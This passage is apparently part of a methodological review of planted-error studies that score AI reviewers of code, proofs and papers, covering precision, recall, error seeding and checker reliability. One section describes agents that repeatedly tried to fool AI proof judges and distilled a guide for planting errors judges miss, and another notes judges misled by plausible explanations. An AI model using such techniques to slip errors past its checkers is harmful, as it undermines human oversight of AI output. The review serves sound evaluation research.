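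The same thing happens to Song's advice to prefer the writer model for reviewing code, because GPT-5.4 had slightly higher recall on code. If about 31% of each model's unmatched flags are real, GPT-5.4 has the higher F1.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that each detected error accounts for only one finding. If some errors drew more than one comment, so that 85 of GPT-5.5's 512 findings described planted errors, its strict F1 would already exceed Reviewer3's. Counting these findings in Litvak's published outputs would give the actual number.

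The ranking of tools also depends on how heavily recall is weighted. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but the general formula, F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* ÷ (β²*P* + *R*), favours recall when β is above 1. With β set to 2, GPT-5.5 leads Reviewer3 by 0.39 to 0.29 under the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues let users of their leaderboard set β themselves because tools differ so much in their balance of precision and recall.

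### Recall has a missing denominator

Recall over all real flaws depends on the number of unplanted flaws as well as the number of planted errors. If a critic catches *c* of *n* planted errors and *u* of *N* unplanted flaws, then

- Planted recall = *c* ÷ *n*
- Recall over all real flaws = (*c* + *u*) ÷ (*n* + *N*)

Checkers can establish *u* by examining the critic's flags. They cannot establish *N* that way, because it includes flaws that nobody flagged.

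Recall on planted errors can differ greatly from recall on all flaws, planted and unplanted. Suppose a critic catches 6 of 10 planted errors and a fifth of the unplanted flaws. Its recall on planted errors is 60%, but its recall on all flaws is 40% if the paper has 10 unplanted flaws and 28% if it has 40. The two measures agree only if the critic finds the same fraction of unplanted flaws as planted ones.

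Attempts to estimate *N* have not gone well. Paina and colleagues tried to work out how many bugs maintainers would eventually fix in their old code. They fitted three curves to the timing of 2,445 fixes over 18 months and extended each one indefinitely, which gave totals of 13,030, 15,089 and 747,859. The curve with the largest total was also the most accurate when they fitted it to the first half of each project's fixes and predicted the second half. It predicted 1,008 of 1,049 later fixes, against 928 and 957 for the others. The known bugs might therefore be 19% of those that maintainers would ever fix, or 0.3%, and none of the three totals includes bugs that nobody would ever fix. They conclude that their data give no finite upper limit.

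Another approach estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two independent critics' findings, much as ecologists estimate the size of a population from recaptured animals. Song's planted errors can test this method because their true total, 150, is known. In the first run, the writer model in a new session matched 56 errors, GPT-5.4 without the request matched 64, and 35 were common to both. The estimate is 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102. The critics were not independent and tended to catch and miss the same errors, which lowers the estimate.

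Litvak considers using catch rates to estimate how many natural errors papers contain. If systems catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, one could assume that papers contain ten times as many natural errors of that type as the systems report. He points out that this fails for types that no system catches, and he does not expect the method to work yet.

Planted recall also depends on the mix of errors the experimenter chooses. With the original request, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of Song's factual errors, 53% of the contradictions, 34% of the gaps in recovery, 26% of the failures to allow for operating conditions and 21% of the missing functions. Its overall recall of 38.4% is the average of those five rates, since Song planted equal numbers of each. If all the errors had been factual, its recall would have been 58%.

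Recall rankings therefore tend to change with the answer key. This is one reason precision rankings were largely the same on Zhang and colleagues' two benchmarks but F1 rankings were not.

### Controls that contain real flaws

When a study scores yes-or-no verdicts on whole items, unplanted flaws in the controls raise the false-alarm rate by an amount that is simple to calculate.

Let *c* now be the share of controls with a real flaw, and *s* the rate at which the critic rejects those. If *f* is its false-alarm rate on truly clean items, then

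observed false-alarm rate = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*

and so

*f* = (observed rate − *cs*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Suppose a critic rejects 30% of the controls, 20% of the controls contain a real flaw, and the critic rejects 80% of those flawed controls. The flawed controls then account for 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the 0.30 rejection rate. The remaining 0.14 comes from the clean controls, which make up 80% of the total, so the false-alarm rate on clean controls is 0.14 ÷ 0.8 = 0.175.

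The correction also changes d-prime, the standard index of how well a reviewer tells flawed items from clean ones. D-prime is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who guesses scores 0. With a hit rate of 0.80, d-prime is 1.37 before the correction and 1.78 after it. The table shows the result for other shares of flawed controls, with the same observed rates and 80% catch rate.

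| Controls with a real flaw | False-alarm rate on clean items | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 1.37 |
| 2% | 0.290 | 1.40 |
| 14% | 0.219 | 1.62 |
| 20% | 0.175 | 1.78 |
| 30% | 0.086 | 2.21 |

The 2% and 14% rows correspond to rates found in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a collection of ordinary-language proofs labelled using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A judge disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, or about 2%, though the disputed proof may still be sound. The 14% rate comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), which translates theorems from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal into formal language. AI audits found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false, and the researchers reviewed the audits' findings by hand.

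Most of those missing assumptions were trivial, so the nitpick problem applies here too. A study could dismiss an objection to one of them as pedantic and still count it as a false alarm, or accept that the theorem as printed is false and not count it. Neither source measured controls in a planted-error study, and a study with short, simple items could have fewer flawed controls than either source suggests.

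The formula also limits how much contamination can be used to explain a critic's false alarms, because the product *cs* cannot exceed the observed false-alarm rate. If a critic rejects 30% of controls and catches 80% of real flaws, at most 37.5% of the controls can be flawed.

### Hits earned for the wrong flaw

Unplanted flaws inflate the hit rate as well, because a critic can reject a planted item without noticing the planted error.

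The false-alarm rate shows roughly how often this happens. A planted item is a control with one error added, so a critic that overlooks that error should reject the item about as often as it rejects a control. If *g* is the rate at which it notices the planted error and the two kinds of rejection are independent, then

observed hit rate = *g* + (1 − *g*) × observed false-alarm rate

In the example above, *g* is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or 0.71. Out of 100 planted items, the critic finds the planted error in about 71. It misses the error in the other 29 but still rejects about nine of them, five because of a real unplanted flaw and four because of a spurious complaint. So about nine of its 80 hits are not evidence that it can find the planted error.

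Correcting only the controls overstates d-prime, because unplanted flaws raised the hit rate too. On planted items with no other flaw, the hit rate would have been 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.175, or 0.76. With the corrected false-alarm rate, that gives a d-prime of 1.65, above the uncorrected 1.37 but below the 1.78 from correcting only the controls.

The calculation can't replace reading the critic's reasons. In the astrophysics pipeline, reading them showed that hits for the wrong flaw were rare. The independence assumption would fail for a critic that stops at the first flaw it finds, because it could stop at an obvious unplanted flaw and miss the planted one.

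When a study scores flags one by one, even those that match the answer key can be wrong about the code. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compares two ways of running AI reviews. One had only two strict hits on the answer key, each in a different artifact. When other graders later reassessed the findings without knowing their origin, they marked eight as factually wrong about the code, including one in each of those two artifacts. The records do not identify which findings they marked wrong, so the number of correct hits could be two, one or none. The study did not recompute recall.

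Planting an error can also fail. In FLAWS, annotators judged about 7% of the sampled errors invalid. If 7% of the "flawed" items in a yes-or-no study have no flaw, a critic that correctly accepts one of them is scored as missing an error. If the critic's observed hit rate is 0.80 and it rejects these items as often as it rejects controls, at a rate of 0.30, its hit rate on the truly flawed items would be about 0.84.

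### What a study has to publish

Readers can recompute precision under every rule if they have *H*, *U* and *F* for each critic. Recall also needs the number of planted errors and the number caught, which may differ from *H* because two flags can describe one error. A study that leaves unmatched flags unchecked can still let others do the checking later if it publishes the following:

- **The base material, the altered copies and the answer key.** Without the originals, nobody can tell whether a flaw was there before the planting.
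- **Every flag in full, with the planted error it matched, if any.** Litvak published the papers, the errors, the systems' comments and his scoring code, so anyone could now measure precision on his benchmark. Song's records are available from him on request.
- **The flags that a system discarded before it reported.** Kwon argues that nobody should mark a run complete until someone has audited what it dropped. The bug-finding data show what filtering can hide. A single run of GPT-5.6 Luna had a strict precision of 7.0% on average, and keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs raised this to 10.5%. Judges had confirmed 85 of 100 sampled findings from one of those runs, so many of the discarded findings were probably real.
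- **A verdict for each checked flag, with its reason.** Totals are not enough, because readers may disagree about what deserves credit. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), on AI systems that look for unstated limitations in scientific papers, sorted 100 unmatched outputs by hand. It classed 13 as incorrect and 40 as real limitations that were more specific than anything on the key. Another 20 repeated limitations that the paper itself had already acknowledged, and a reader could reasonably count those either way.
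- **For yes-or-no verdicts, the result for each item and the critic's reasons, on controls as well as planted items.** An audit of the controls supplies *c*, and the critic's reasons show which hits it earned for the planted error.
- **The method of averaging and the treatment of failed or empty reviews.** Averaging F1 over reviews, as Song does, gives Gemini 2.5 Flash with the request 24.0%, whereas the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall is 25.5%. Failed sessions matter too. GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher F1 with the request than without it (32.3% against 32.1%) if failed sessions are left out, and a lower one (30.9% against 31.8%) if they count as reviews that found nothing.

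A study that checks only a random sample of its unmatched flags can put the confirmed share into the formula for verified precision. Verified precision then has a smaller margin of error than the confirmed share, because the sampling error affects only the unmatched flags. Suppose experts checked 100 of GPT-5.5's 441 unmatched findings on Litvak's papers and confirmed half. Then *x* would be 50%, give or take about ten percentage points, and verified precision would be 57%, give or take about eight.

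## How often unmatched flags point to real flaws

The false-alarm rule understates a critic's precision badly if most unmatched flags are real, but only slightly if almost none are. Checks so far have given very different results. AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings that Paina and colleagues sampled from old code, but the experts who examined flags on five scientific papers for Son and colleagues reported only one real error. Evidence from proofs, hardware designs and chatbot answers helps explain why the share of unmatched flags that are real varies so much.

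### Proofs from four sources

In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) planted errors in mathematical proofs to learn which ones AI judges overlook. One AI agent altered a correct proof and adjusted the later steps so that nothing contradicted the change. Another confirmed that the change broke a step in the argument. Three judges then read the altered proof independently, without seeing the original, and listed every error they could find. Another agent decided whether each list included the planted error.

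The researchers chose base material that they had reason to think was sound, but the judges also reported errors other than the planted ones. The table shows how many of these one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported.

| Base material | Reviews | Unmatched flags | Flags per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research manuscripts with arguments reportedly formalised in Lean | 131 | 27 | 0.21 |
| Olympiad solutions | 600 | 974 | 1.62 |
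| Research papers from arXiv, a preprint site | 150 | 907 | 6.05 |
| Graduate lecture notes | 293 | 4,947 | 16.88 |

Nobody checked whether any of these flags were correct. Many of them are probably repeats, because the 293 reviews of lecture notes covered altered copies of only ten documents. If every review of a document raised the same flags, the 4,947 flags would include about 170 distinct ones.

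The false-alarm rule would give this judge very different scores on the four sources, although the judge followed the same prompt each time. On the lecture notes, the judge missed the planted error in 34 reviews, so at most 259 flags matched and its strict precision was about 5%. On the Lean-checked manuscripts, its strict precision could have been as high as 80%.

The extra flags do not seem to have distracted the judge from the planted errors. On the lecture notes, it made an average of 17.2 other flags when it caught the planted error and 15.7 when it missed it. But on the arXiv papers, it made fewer other flags when it caught the error (5.5) than when it missed it (7.1).

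### Why lecture notes drew 80 times as many flags

The lecture notes may contain more mistakes. They come from five graduate courses at MIT and have probably had less scrutiny than a journal article. The arXiv papers may have had less scrutiny than you would expect from their label, since only one of the five used for the count had a journal publication listed on its arXiv page. A language model wrote the olympiad solutions, and Shabadi and colleagues kept only those labelled correct. OpenAI, which published the manuscripts in the first row, reports that it formalised every argument in them, so a broken argument there would be surprising.

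If that explanation is right, the Lean-checked manuscripts show how often the judge raises false flags. Suppose all 0.21 flags per review on those manuscripts are false, and the judge raises false flags at the same rate on every text. Then 97% of its flags on the arXiv papers and 99% of those on the lecture notes would point to real flaws. But the judge may well raise more false flags when a text is harder to follow.

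Lecturers write notes for students who attended the earlier classes, so a proof may depend on an assumption stated weeks before. Shabadi and colleagues also used extracts, which can separate a proof from the definitions it needs. In their prompt, they told the judge not to make general requests for more detail, but also to look for hidden assumptions. The judge could therefore correctly flag an assumption as missing from the extract even though the course had already stated it. Some of the notes were PDF files, and converting these to text can damage formulas, as it did in the work of Son and colleagues.

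The lecture notes, arXiv papers and Lean-checked manuscripts all average about ten thousand words per document, so length cannot explain the differences among them. The olympiad solutions are shorter, which makes them look better than they should when flags are counted per review. If a solution is 500 words long, 1.62 flags per review is more than three per thousand words, about twice the rate for the lecture notes.

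The prompt also required the judge to report every concrete error, even one that left the conclusion true. The prompt was the same for all four sources, so it cannot have produced an 80-fold difference by itself. But it may have raised the count most on the lecture notes, because informal writing has more small slips to report.

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could test:

| Explanation for the flags on lecture notes | Result to expect if it is right |
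|---|---|
| The notes contain many mistakes | Mathematicians confirm most flags in a random sample |
| The extracts lack context | Most flags disappear when the judge can read the whole course |
| Conversion damaged the formulas | Most flags disappear when the judge reads the original pages |
| The prompt was too strict | Most flags disappear when the researchers request only errors that break a result |

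The first test would be the most useful, and a sample of 50 flags is enough to tell whether about half or about 90% are real. Separate counts for each severity grade would also help. The judge labelled each flag minor, major or critical, but the published counts combine all three.

### Hardware designs that pass their tests

Most unmatched reports can be wrong when the base material is short and thoroughly tested. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review small circuit designs written in Verilog. The benchmark has 114 specifications, each with one design that passed its simulation tests and one that failed. For each review, a model received a specification and one of its two designs, labeled the design correct or buggy, and gave a short reason.

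The models rejected the passing designs in 325 of 1,368 reviews (24%). The rate ranged from 1.8% for the best models to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Mahmud read the rejections and found three common causes: models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements not in the specification, or objected to constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language.

In one clear exception, all 12 models correctly rejected a design that had passed the simulation tests. Its specification included a Karnaugh map, a grid that gives the required output for each combination of inputs. For one combination the required output was 1, but the design produced 0. At least 12 of the 325 rejections (4%) therefore identified a real flaw. The true number could be higher, since the tests do not cover every input and Mahmud did not formally verify the designs.

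This one design had a large effect on the results for the best reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two passing designs, so half of its supposed false alarms were correct. GPT-4.1 rejected 67, and only its rejection of this design is known to be right. The share of unmatched reports that point to real flaws can therefore differ greatly between critics, even on identical base material.

The 4% figure is probably low for code in general, because the designs have at most 134 lines and Mahmud had already removed tasks whose specification was incomplete or contradicted the reference design. Few experimenters prepare base material so carefully, and large projects like those that Paina and colleagues used have much more code that could contain flaws.

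### A second look at "flawless" answers

In the re-check of "flawless" ChatGPT answers described earlier, reviewers who had a critique found a serious problem in 24% of cases. In a separate test by McAleese and colleagues, a second rater without a critique marked down "flawless" answers as severely only 6% of the time.

Human ratings had clearly missed real flaws, but the critiques may not explain the whole gap between 6% and 24%. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Those answers may have been worse than average, so a second rater might have marked down more than 6% of them even without seeing the critiques. To isolate the effect of the critiques, the researchers would have had to give the same answers to two groups of raters and show the critiques to only one group.

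The 24% figure covers whole critiques, as the answers on CriticGPT's rating form do, so it is not the share of flags that were real. If every critique made two comments, between 12% and 24% of the comments would describe a serious flaw. Comments about real but minor flaws would add to that share, because they would not have lowered the rating substantially. The critic was trained on code, and most of these answers were not code, so the share could be higher on programs.

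### Estimating how many flaws nobody reported

Checking a critic's flags shows how many real flaws it found, and planted errors offer a way to estimate how many it missed. Software engineers call this method error seeding, and in 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM wrote about the statistics of validating programs. Cameron (2013) explains in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that if the planted errors are representative of the real ones, the share of planted errors that testers find indicates how effective their testing is overall.

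Suppose an experimenter plants *S* errors, a reviewer catches *s* of them, and checkers confirm *n* other flaws that the reviewer reported. If the reviewer catches both kinds of error equally often, then

total unplanted flaws ≈ *n* ÷ (*s* ÷ *S*)

This is the mark-recapture method from ecology, with planted errors in place of marked animals. It fails if planted errors are easier or harder to find than real flaws.

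The earlier estimate of 7.3 mistakes per paper for *To Err Is Human* used error seeding, dividing the confirmed mistakes by a planted recall of 60%. That recall comes from only 90 planted mistakes and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which alone gives a range of 6.3 to 8.8 mistakes per paper. The true uncertainty is greater because all 90 mistakes were in copies of the same five papers.

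The formula also gives a wrong answer if it counts flags that aren't real flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol caught about 88% of the planted errors in the lecture notes and made 16.88 other flags per review. If all of those flags were real, the formula would estimate about 19 flaws per document. If only a tenth were real, it would estimate about two. Someone has to check the unmatched flags, or at least a sample, before planted errors can be used to estimate the number of flaws.

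Recall on planted errors also needs checking. In Mahmud's benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the failing designs buggy but gave the right reason for only 41%. Dividing by 74% instead of 41% would cut the estimated total number of errors by about 45%. A seeding study should therefore count a planted error as caught only when the reviewer describes that error.

Even with careful checking, results from different reviewers can lead to different estimates of the total number of unplanted flaws in the same work. In the earlier invented example of a program with ten planted errors, reviewer A caught six and reported one real unplanted flaw, which implies fewer than two unplanted flaws in total. Reviewer B caught five and reported four, which implies eight. Reviewer C caught five and reported seven, which implies 14. Together, the three reviewers found ten different unplanted flaws, so the estimates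 from A and B must be too low.

### Are planted errors as easy to catch as natural ones?

If a checker catches natural flaws half as often as planted ones, seeding estimates half the true number of natural flaws. The table shows what this could mean for *To Err Is Human*, using its 263 confirmed mistakes and different assumptions about how many natural mistakes the checker catches.

| Natural mistakes caught | Implied mistakes per paper |
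|---|---|
| 30% | 14.6 |
| 45% | 9.7 |
| 60% (same as planted) | 7.3 |
| 75% | 5.8 |

Researchers have compared planted and natural errors in a few settings, with conflicting results.

Mahmud compared two faulty versions of each of 42 hardware designs, one with a real bug that a language model had made while writing the code and one with a planted bug. Each planted bug was a single small change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models reviewed both versions of every design, and they missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Ten of the models missed more real bugs than planted ones. He suggests that planted bugs are easier to spot because each is one visibly odd symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code written to look right.

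How much the error in a seeding estimate matters depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose there are 100 real bugs. At these rates, reviewers would find about 94, and dividing by their 98% recall on planted bugs would give a total of 96, which is only 4% too low. But that total implies that fewer than two bugs remain, when there are really nearly six. The error in the number remaining matters far more to someone deciding whether a design is ready to manufacture.

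Bad labels can make natural errors look harder to detect than they are. Before making this comparison, Mahmud removed six designs that failed their tests only because of quirks in how the simulator handles timing. These designs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses in the original set of 120, because the models had mostly called them correct.

**Database queries.** In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found a much wider gap. They audited a system that answers questions by writing database queries and withholds any answer whose confidence score is too low. The score is an automatic filter, not a reviewer that writes critiques, but the comparison between planted and natural errors is the same.

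The researchers took answers labelled correct and planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. Four kinds, such as a query to a table that does not exist, broke rules that the system can check mechanically, and it withheld every answer with one of these errors. The other four, such as a wrong time period or an answer to only part of the question, needed a language model's judgment, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of those answers. When the answering model had made the error itself, the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers.

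Even 43.7% overstates how well the system detected real errors, because it also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. If it would have withheld the same share of the wrong answers for unrelated reasons, it detected about 12% of the real errors ((43.7 − 35.7) ÷ (100 − 35.7)). The planted errors allow a similar correction, because the researchers recorded which answers the system was already withholding before they planted anything. Among the answers it wasn't already withholding, the system withheld 115 of the 152 with planted errors that needed judgment, or 76%. Someone who estimated the total number of real errors by dividing the number detected by 0.76 would get about a sixth of the true number.

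Part of this gap comes from the choice of planted errors, which were the kinds of failure the system's checks were meant to catch. Real errors included misreadings of the question, which the model can repeat every time it answers. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model decided which answers were right. When the researchers relabelled the answers with a rebuilt labeller, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Venkat and Anjali still conclude that planted errors overstate how well a system detects real ones.

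McAleese and colleagues found the opposite when they compared bugs that programmers had inserted into ChatGPT's code with bugs that ChatGPT had made and a rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and human reviewers were less likely to write a comprehensive critique of code that contained them.

How the researchers collected the two sets explains much of this. They asked programmers to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, so many of the easiest bugs never entered the set. The natural bugs were selected in the opposite way, since a person had already caught every one. The comparison left out ChatGPT's harder mistakes, including those in answers that raters called "flawless".

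### Choosing how hard the planted errors are

These results conflict partly because experimenters decide how hard their planted errors are to detect. Shabadi and colleagues varied the difficulty while keeping the proofs and judges the same. They let agents repeatedly try to fool a judge, then had a model summarise the successful methods in a guide. On new proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.5 times as likely to miss errors planted with the guide as those planted without it, and Claude Opus 5 was 3.5 times as likely.

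Some of these errors were tiny. In a paper about knots, an agent replaced one condition in the definition of a "boundary slope" with a weaker one. Under the new definition, a later theorem that a knot has only finitely many boundary slopes no longer applies. All three judges missed the change. A critic would have much lower planted recall on errors like this than on swapped operators, so a seeding estimate would be correspondingly higher, even though the natural flaws were the same.

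Filtering the planted errors can have a similar effect. Xi and colleagues removed planted errors that a model could easily find, whereas Song did not filter the writer model's errors this way. Recall measured on these two kinds of planted errors would give different estimates for the same paper.

Experimenters could try to make planted errors resemble natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the kinds of mistakes that models really make. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the smaller classifiers did poorly, so the inserted bugs at least left no obvious signs of tampering. But planted errors without such signs can still differ from natural ones in type and difficulty. Litvak says it is unknown how the distribution of his planted errors compares with that of errors in real papers.

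Testing a critic on a list of known natural flaws can't settle the comparison between planted and natural flaws, because someone has already noticed every flaw on the list. A critic may catch those more easily than the flaws everyone missed, which are the ones seeding is supposed to count. A study that reports a seeding estimate can at least plant errors by several methods, from one-word changes to errors that have already fooled a critic, and show how much the estimate changes.

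## How far the after-the-fact checks can be trusted

An experimenter knows that a planted error is real because they put it there. When a flag matches no planted error, an adjudicator has to judge whether the program or proof is wrong, with no known answer to check that opinion against. Matching a flag to the answer key also takes judgment, but the scorer only has to compare two descriptions.

### Agreement between checkers

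McAleese and colleagues' raters agreed more about the planted bug than about a critique's other qualities. When they chose the better of two critiques, they often disagreed if the code was a poorly rated ChatGPT answer with no bug description, and agreed much more often if it had a planted bug with a description. Knowing the bug seemed to help them choose, but the two sets of code differed in other ways too, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

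Critics that learned only from comparisons on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the raters' preferences were inconsistent.

Experts who grade mathematical proofs disagree too. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs written by language models, several experts independently graded answers to 43 questions, giving 144 pairs of judgments. The pairs agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic, where random yes-or-no answers with equal odds would agree 50% of the time. Sometimes a second grader marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists and applies. A checker with the same gap in knowledge would wrongly confirm a flag against the use of that theorem.

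Checkers can also disagree because one of them overlooked something. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of human teaching assistants agreed on the quality of a student's solution 86.67% of the time, and often differed when one of them had missed an error. Both groups agreed less with a language model (67.33% and 62.67%) because it often spotted genuine mistakes but graded them more harshly than the assistants did.

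In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker and the human checkers also disagreed about severity. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the AI checker rated 76 as substantive and the human checkers rated 86, but only 62 were on both lists. They therefore disagreed about the severity of 38 mistakes that both accepted as real. This makes precision on serious flaws alone less certain than precision on all flaws.

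### What the checker reads first

An adjudicator is in a worse position than a proof grader, because they start with a confident claim that something is wrong. In *To Err Is Human*, the team that built the AI checker also divided up the job of judging its flags. Each flag seems to have had one judge, who knew where it came from and had an interest in the result. McAleese and colleagues saw a related bias in raters, who typically scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

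*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to separate the critique's influence from chance, but they illustrate the risk that two checkers who have read the same flag may agree because of how it was argued.

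A second checker may not catch a mistake if both checkers see the same advice. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions, but they could consult an AI-generated judgment. If both relied on it, they would agree even where it was wrong.

Other evidence suggests that people are not so easily swayed by model output. After its human judges had graded several hundred proofs, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) began giving them summaries written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often afterwards as before. Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques hardly changed the share of participants' critiques that were valid. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors start from a critic's comments, the contractors commonly deleted some of them.

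Even a checker who resists persuasion may be unable to reach a verdict. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Model-written critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

Some checkers say they have not determined whether a flaw is real. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists evaluated reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with finding a problem in a paper's raw code, but added "if true". A study that allows only "real" and "spurious" as verdicts would have to record that answer as one or the other.

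### Language models as checkers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that AI judges that read both images and text could be misled too, accepting a wrong answer when it came with a plausible explanation. Telling ten judges in the prompt to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 for another.

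Checkers can also answer first when adjudicating, by reading the passage and writing down any problems before they see the flag. This takes longer, and they may miss flaws that are real, but if they find the flagged flaw unaided, that counts as independent confirmation.

AI judges make mistakes in both directions. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares AI and human grading of university-level proofs, experts passed 67.7% of the solutions, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, often because it missed subtle gaps in the logic. A judge this lenient would reject real flags if it were used to check them. Other models penalised valid solutions for skipping steps any expert would accept, and they would probably confirm spurious flags about missing detail. Even where overall pass rates are similar, individual verdicts may differ. In *GTBench* (2026), three experts each graded graph theory proofs and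 agreed only moderately with an AI judge in most comparisons, with kappa values from 0.48 to 0.64.

Agreement was higher in *Solver to System* (2026), where models had to explain why a corrupted program for solving equations was invalid. An expert and an AI judge independently checked 20 of the explanations for false claims about the code and agreed on 18. In the other two, the judge saw a false claim and the expert didn't. With only 20 cases, the true agreement rate could be from 70% to 97%.

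The choice of checker can also favour one of the critics under test. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three language models to vote on general flags, Python code to test numerical flags, and a computer-algebra module to check mathematical flags. For the leading AI systems, these checks rejected 3% of the general flags, but 30% of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers. Critics may be worse at mathematics, or the algebra module may reject flags more readily than the panel does. The study's human check does not show which explanation is right, because it covered one paper and only the detection of planted errors.

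The algebra module is also part of Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer and one of the systems they tested. If the module wrongly accepts a claim while Skepthical writes its review, it will probably accept the claim again when it is used to check the review. Skepthical's true false-positive rates may therefore be higher than the reported 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning.

### Correcting for checker error

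A study can correct its results if it knows how often its checkers go wrong. Let *c* be the share of flags that they confirm, *s* the share of real flags that they confirm, *t* the share of spurious flags that they reject, and *p* the true share of flags that are real. The confirmed flags are the real ones that the checkers accept plus the spurious ones that they fail to reject:

*c* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

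Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*c* + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

The formula works only if *s* + *t* is above 1, which means the checkers do better than guessing. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The checkers in *To Err Is Human* confirmed 83.2% of the flags. Nobody measured *s* or *t* for them, so the values in this table are assumptions.

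| Spurious flags rejected (*t*) | True share if checkers confirm 95% of real flags | True share if they confirm 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 98% |
| 80% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 74% | 95% |
| 30% | 53% | 88% |

If the checkers confirm 95% of real flags and reject 80% of spurious ones, their two kinds of error nearly cancel and the reported figure is about right. If they reject only half of the spurious flags, the true share of real flags is 74%. The last column is higher because checkers who wrongly reject 15% of real flags could hardly have confirmed 83% of all flags unless nearly all the flags were real.

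Checkers' errors distort the results more when few flags are real. If only five of 100 unmatched flags are real, checkers who confirm 95% of real flags and reject 90% of spurious ones will confirm about five real flags and nine or ten spurious ones. The reported share of real flags will then be 14%, nearly three times the true share.

The nearest available measurement of *t* comes from *HalluJudge* (2026), which tested whether AI judges can detect code-review comments that don't fit the code. On software projects at Atlassian, the best judges had a precision and a recall of 0.85. Recall here is the share of such comments that the judge caught, so *t* would be 0.85. The value of *s* would be 0.85 if such comments made up half of the total and 0.96 if they made up a fifth. But a comment can fit the code and still be wrong about it, so these judges might do worse on spurious flags in general.

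### Control flags with known answers

Experimenters can measure *s* and *t* for their own checkers by mixing in flags they already know to be true or false. Planted errors supply both kinds. In the file function, the claim that the last line erases the file is true of the altered copy and false of the original, which opens the file for reading. Experimenters can include the claim once with each copy, preferably giving the two versions to different checkers.

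These controls may be too easy to reject. Anyone who knows Python can see which mode the last line uses, but rejecting the flag about `..` requires knowing what `os.path.abspath` does. If critics' own mistakes are more convincing than the controls, the study will overestimate *t*. A better source of known-false flags is the critics' earlier output, using only claims that a test has refuted.

A modest number of controls can be enough. If checkers reject 40 of 50 known-false flags, *t* is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. With *s* at 95%, the corrected figure for *To Err Is Human* varies only from 82% to 86% across that range of *t*.

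Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used controls that test only *s*. They had three Claude models review 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. The reviews rejected patches labelled correct 27 times. To find out whether these complaints were sound, Shen and colleagues mixed them with 27 decoys, which were rejections of patches labelled wrong. AI coders then judged them all without knowing which were the supposed false alarms. The coders found a real and relevant defect in 24 of the 27 decoys. If all the decoys were sound, *s* was at least 0.89. The study could not measure *t* because the batch contained no known-false complaints.

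### Rechecking only the unmatched flags

Adjudicators usually skip the flags that matched the answer key, which introduces another bias. Shen and colleagues point to discrepant analysis, a known fault in research on medical tests, in which researchers recheck only the cases where a new test disagrees with the reference standard. Rechecking can then only change results in the new test's favour. Similarly, if adjudicators examine only unmatched flags, a critic can gain credit for real flaws but can't lose credit for a matched flag that turns out to be wrong.

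Shen and colleagues avoided this by rechecking the labels of all 90 patches against written rules. Eleven labels changed, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

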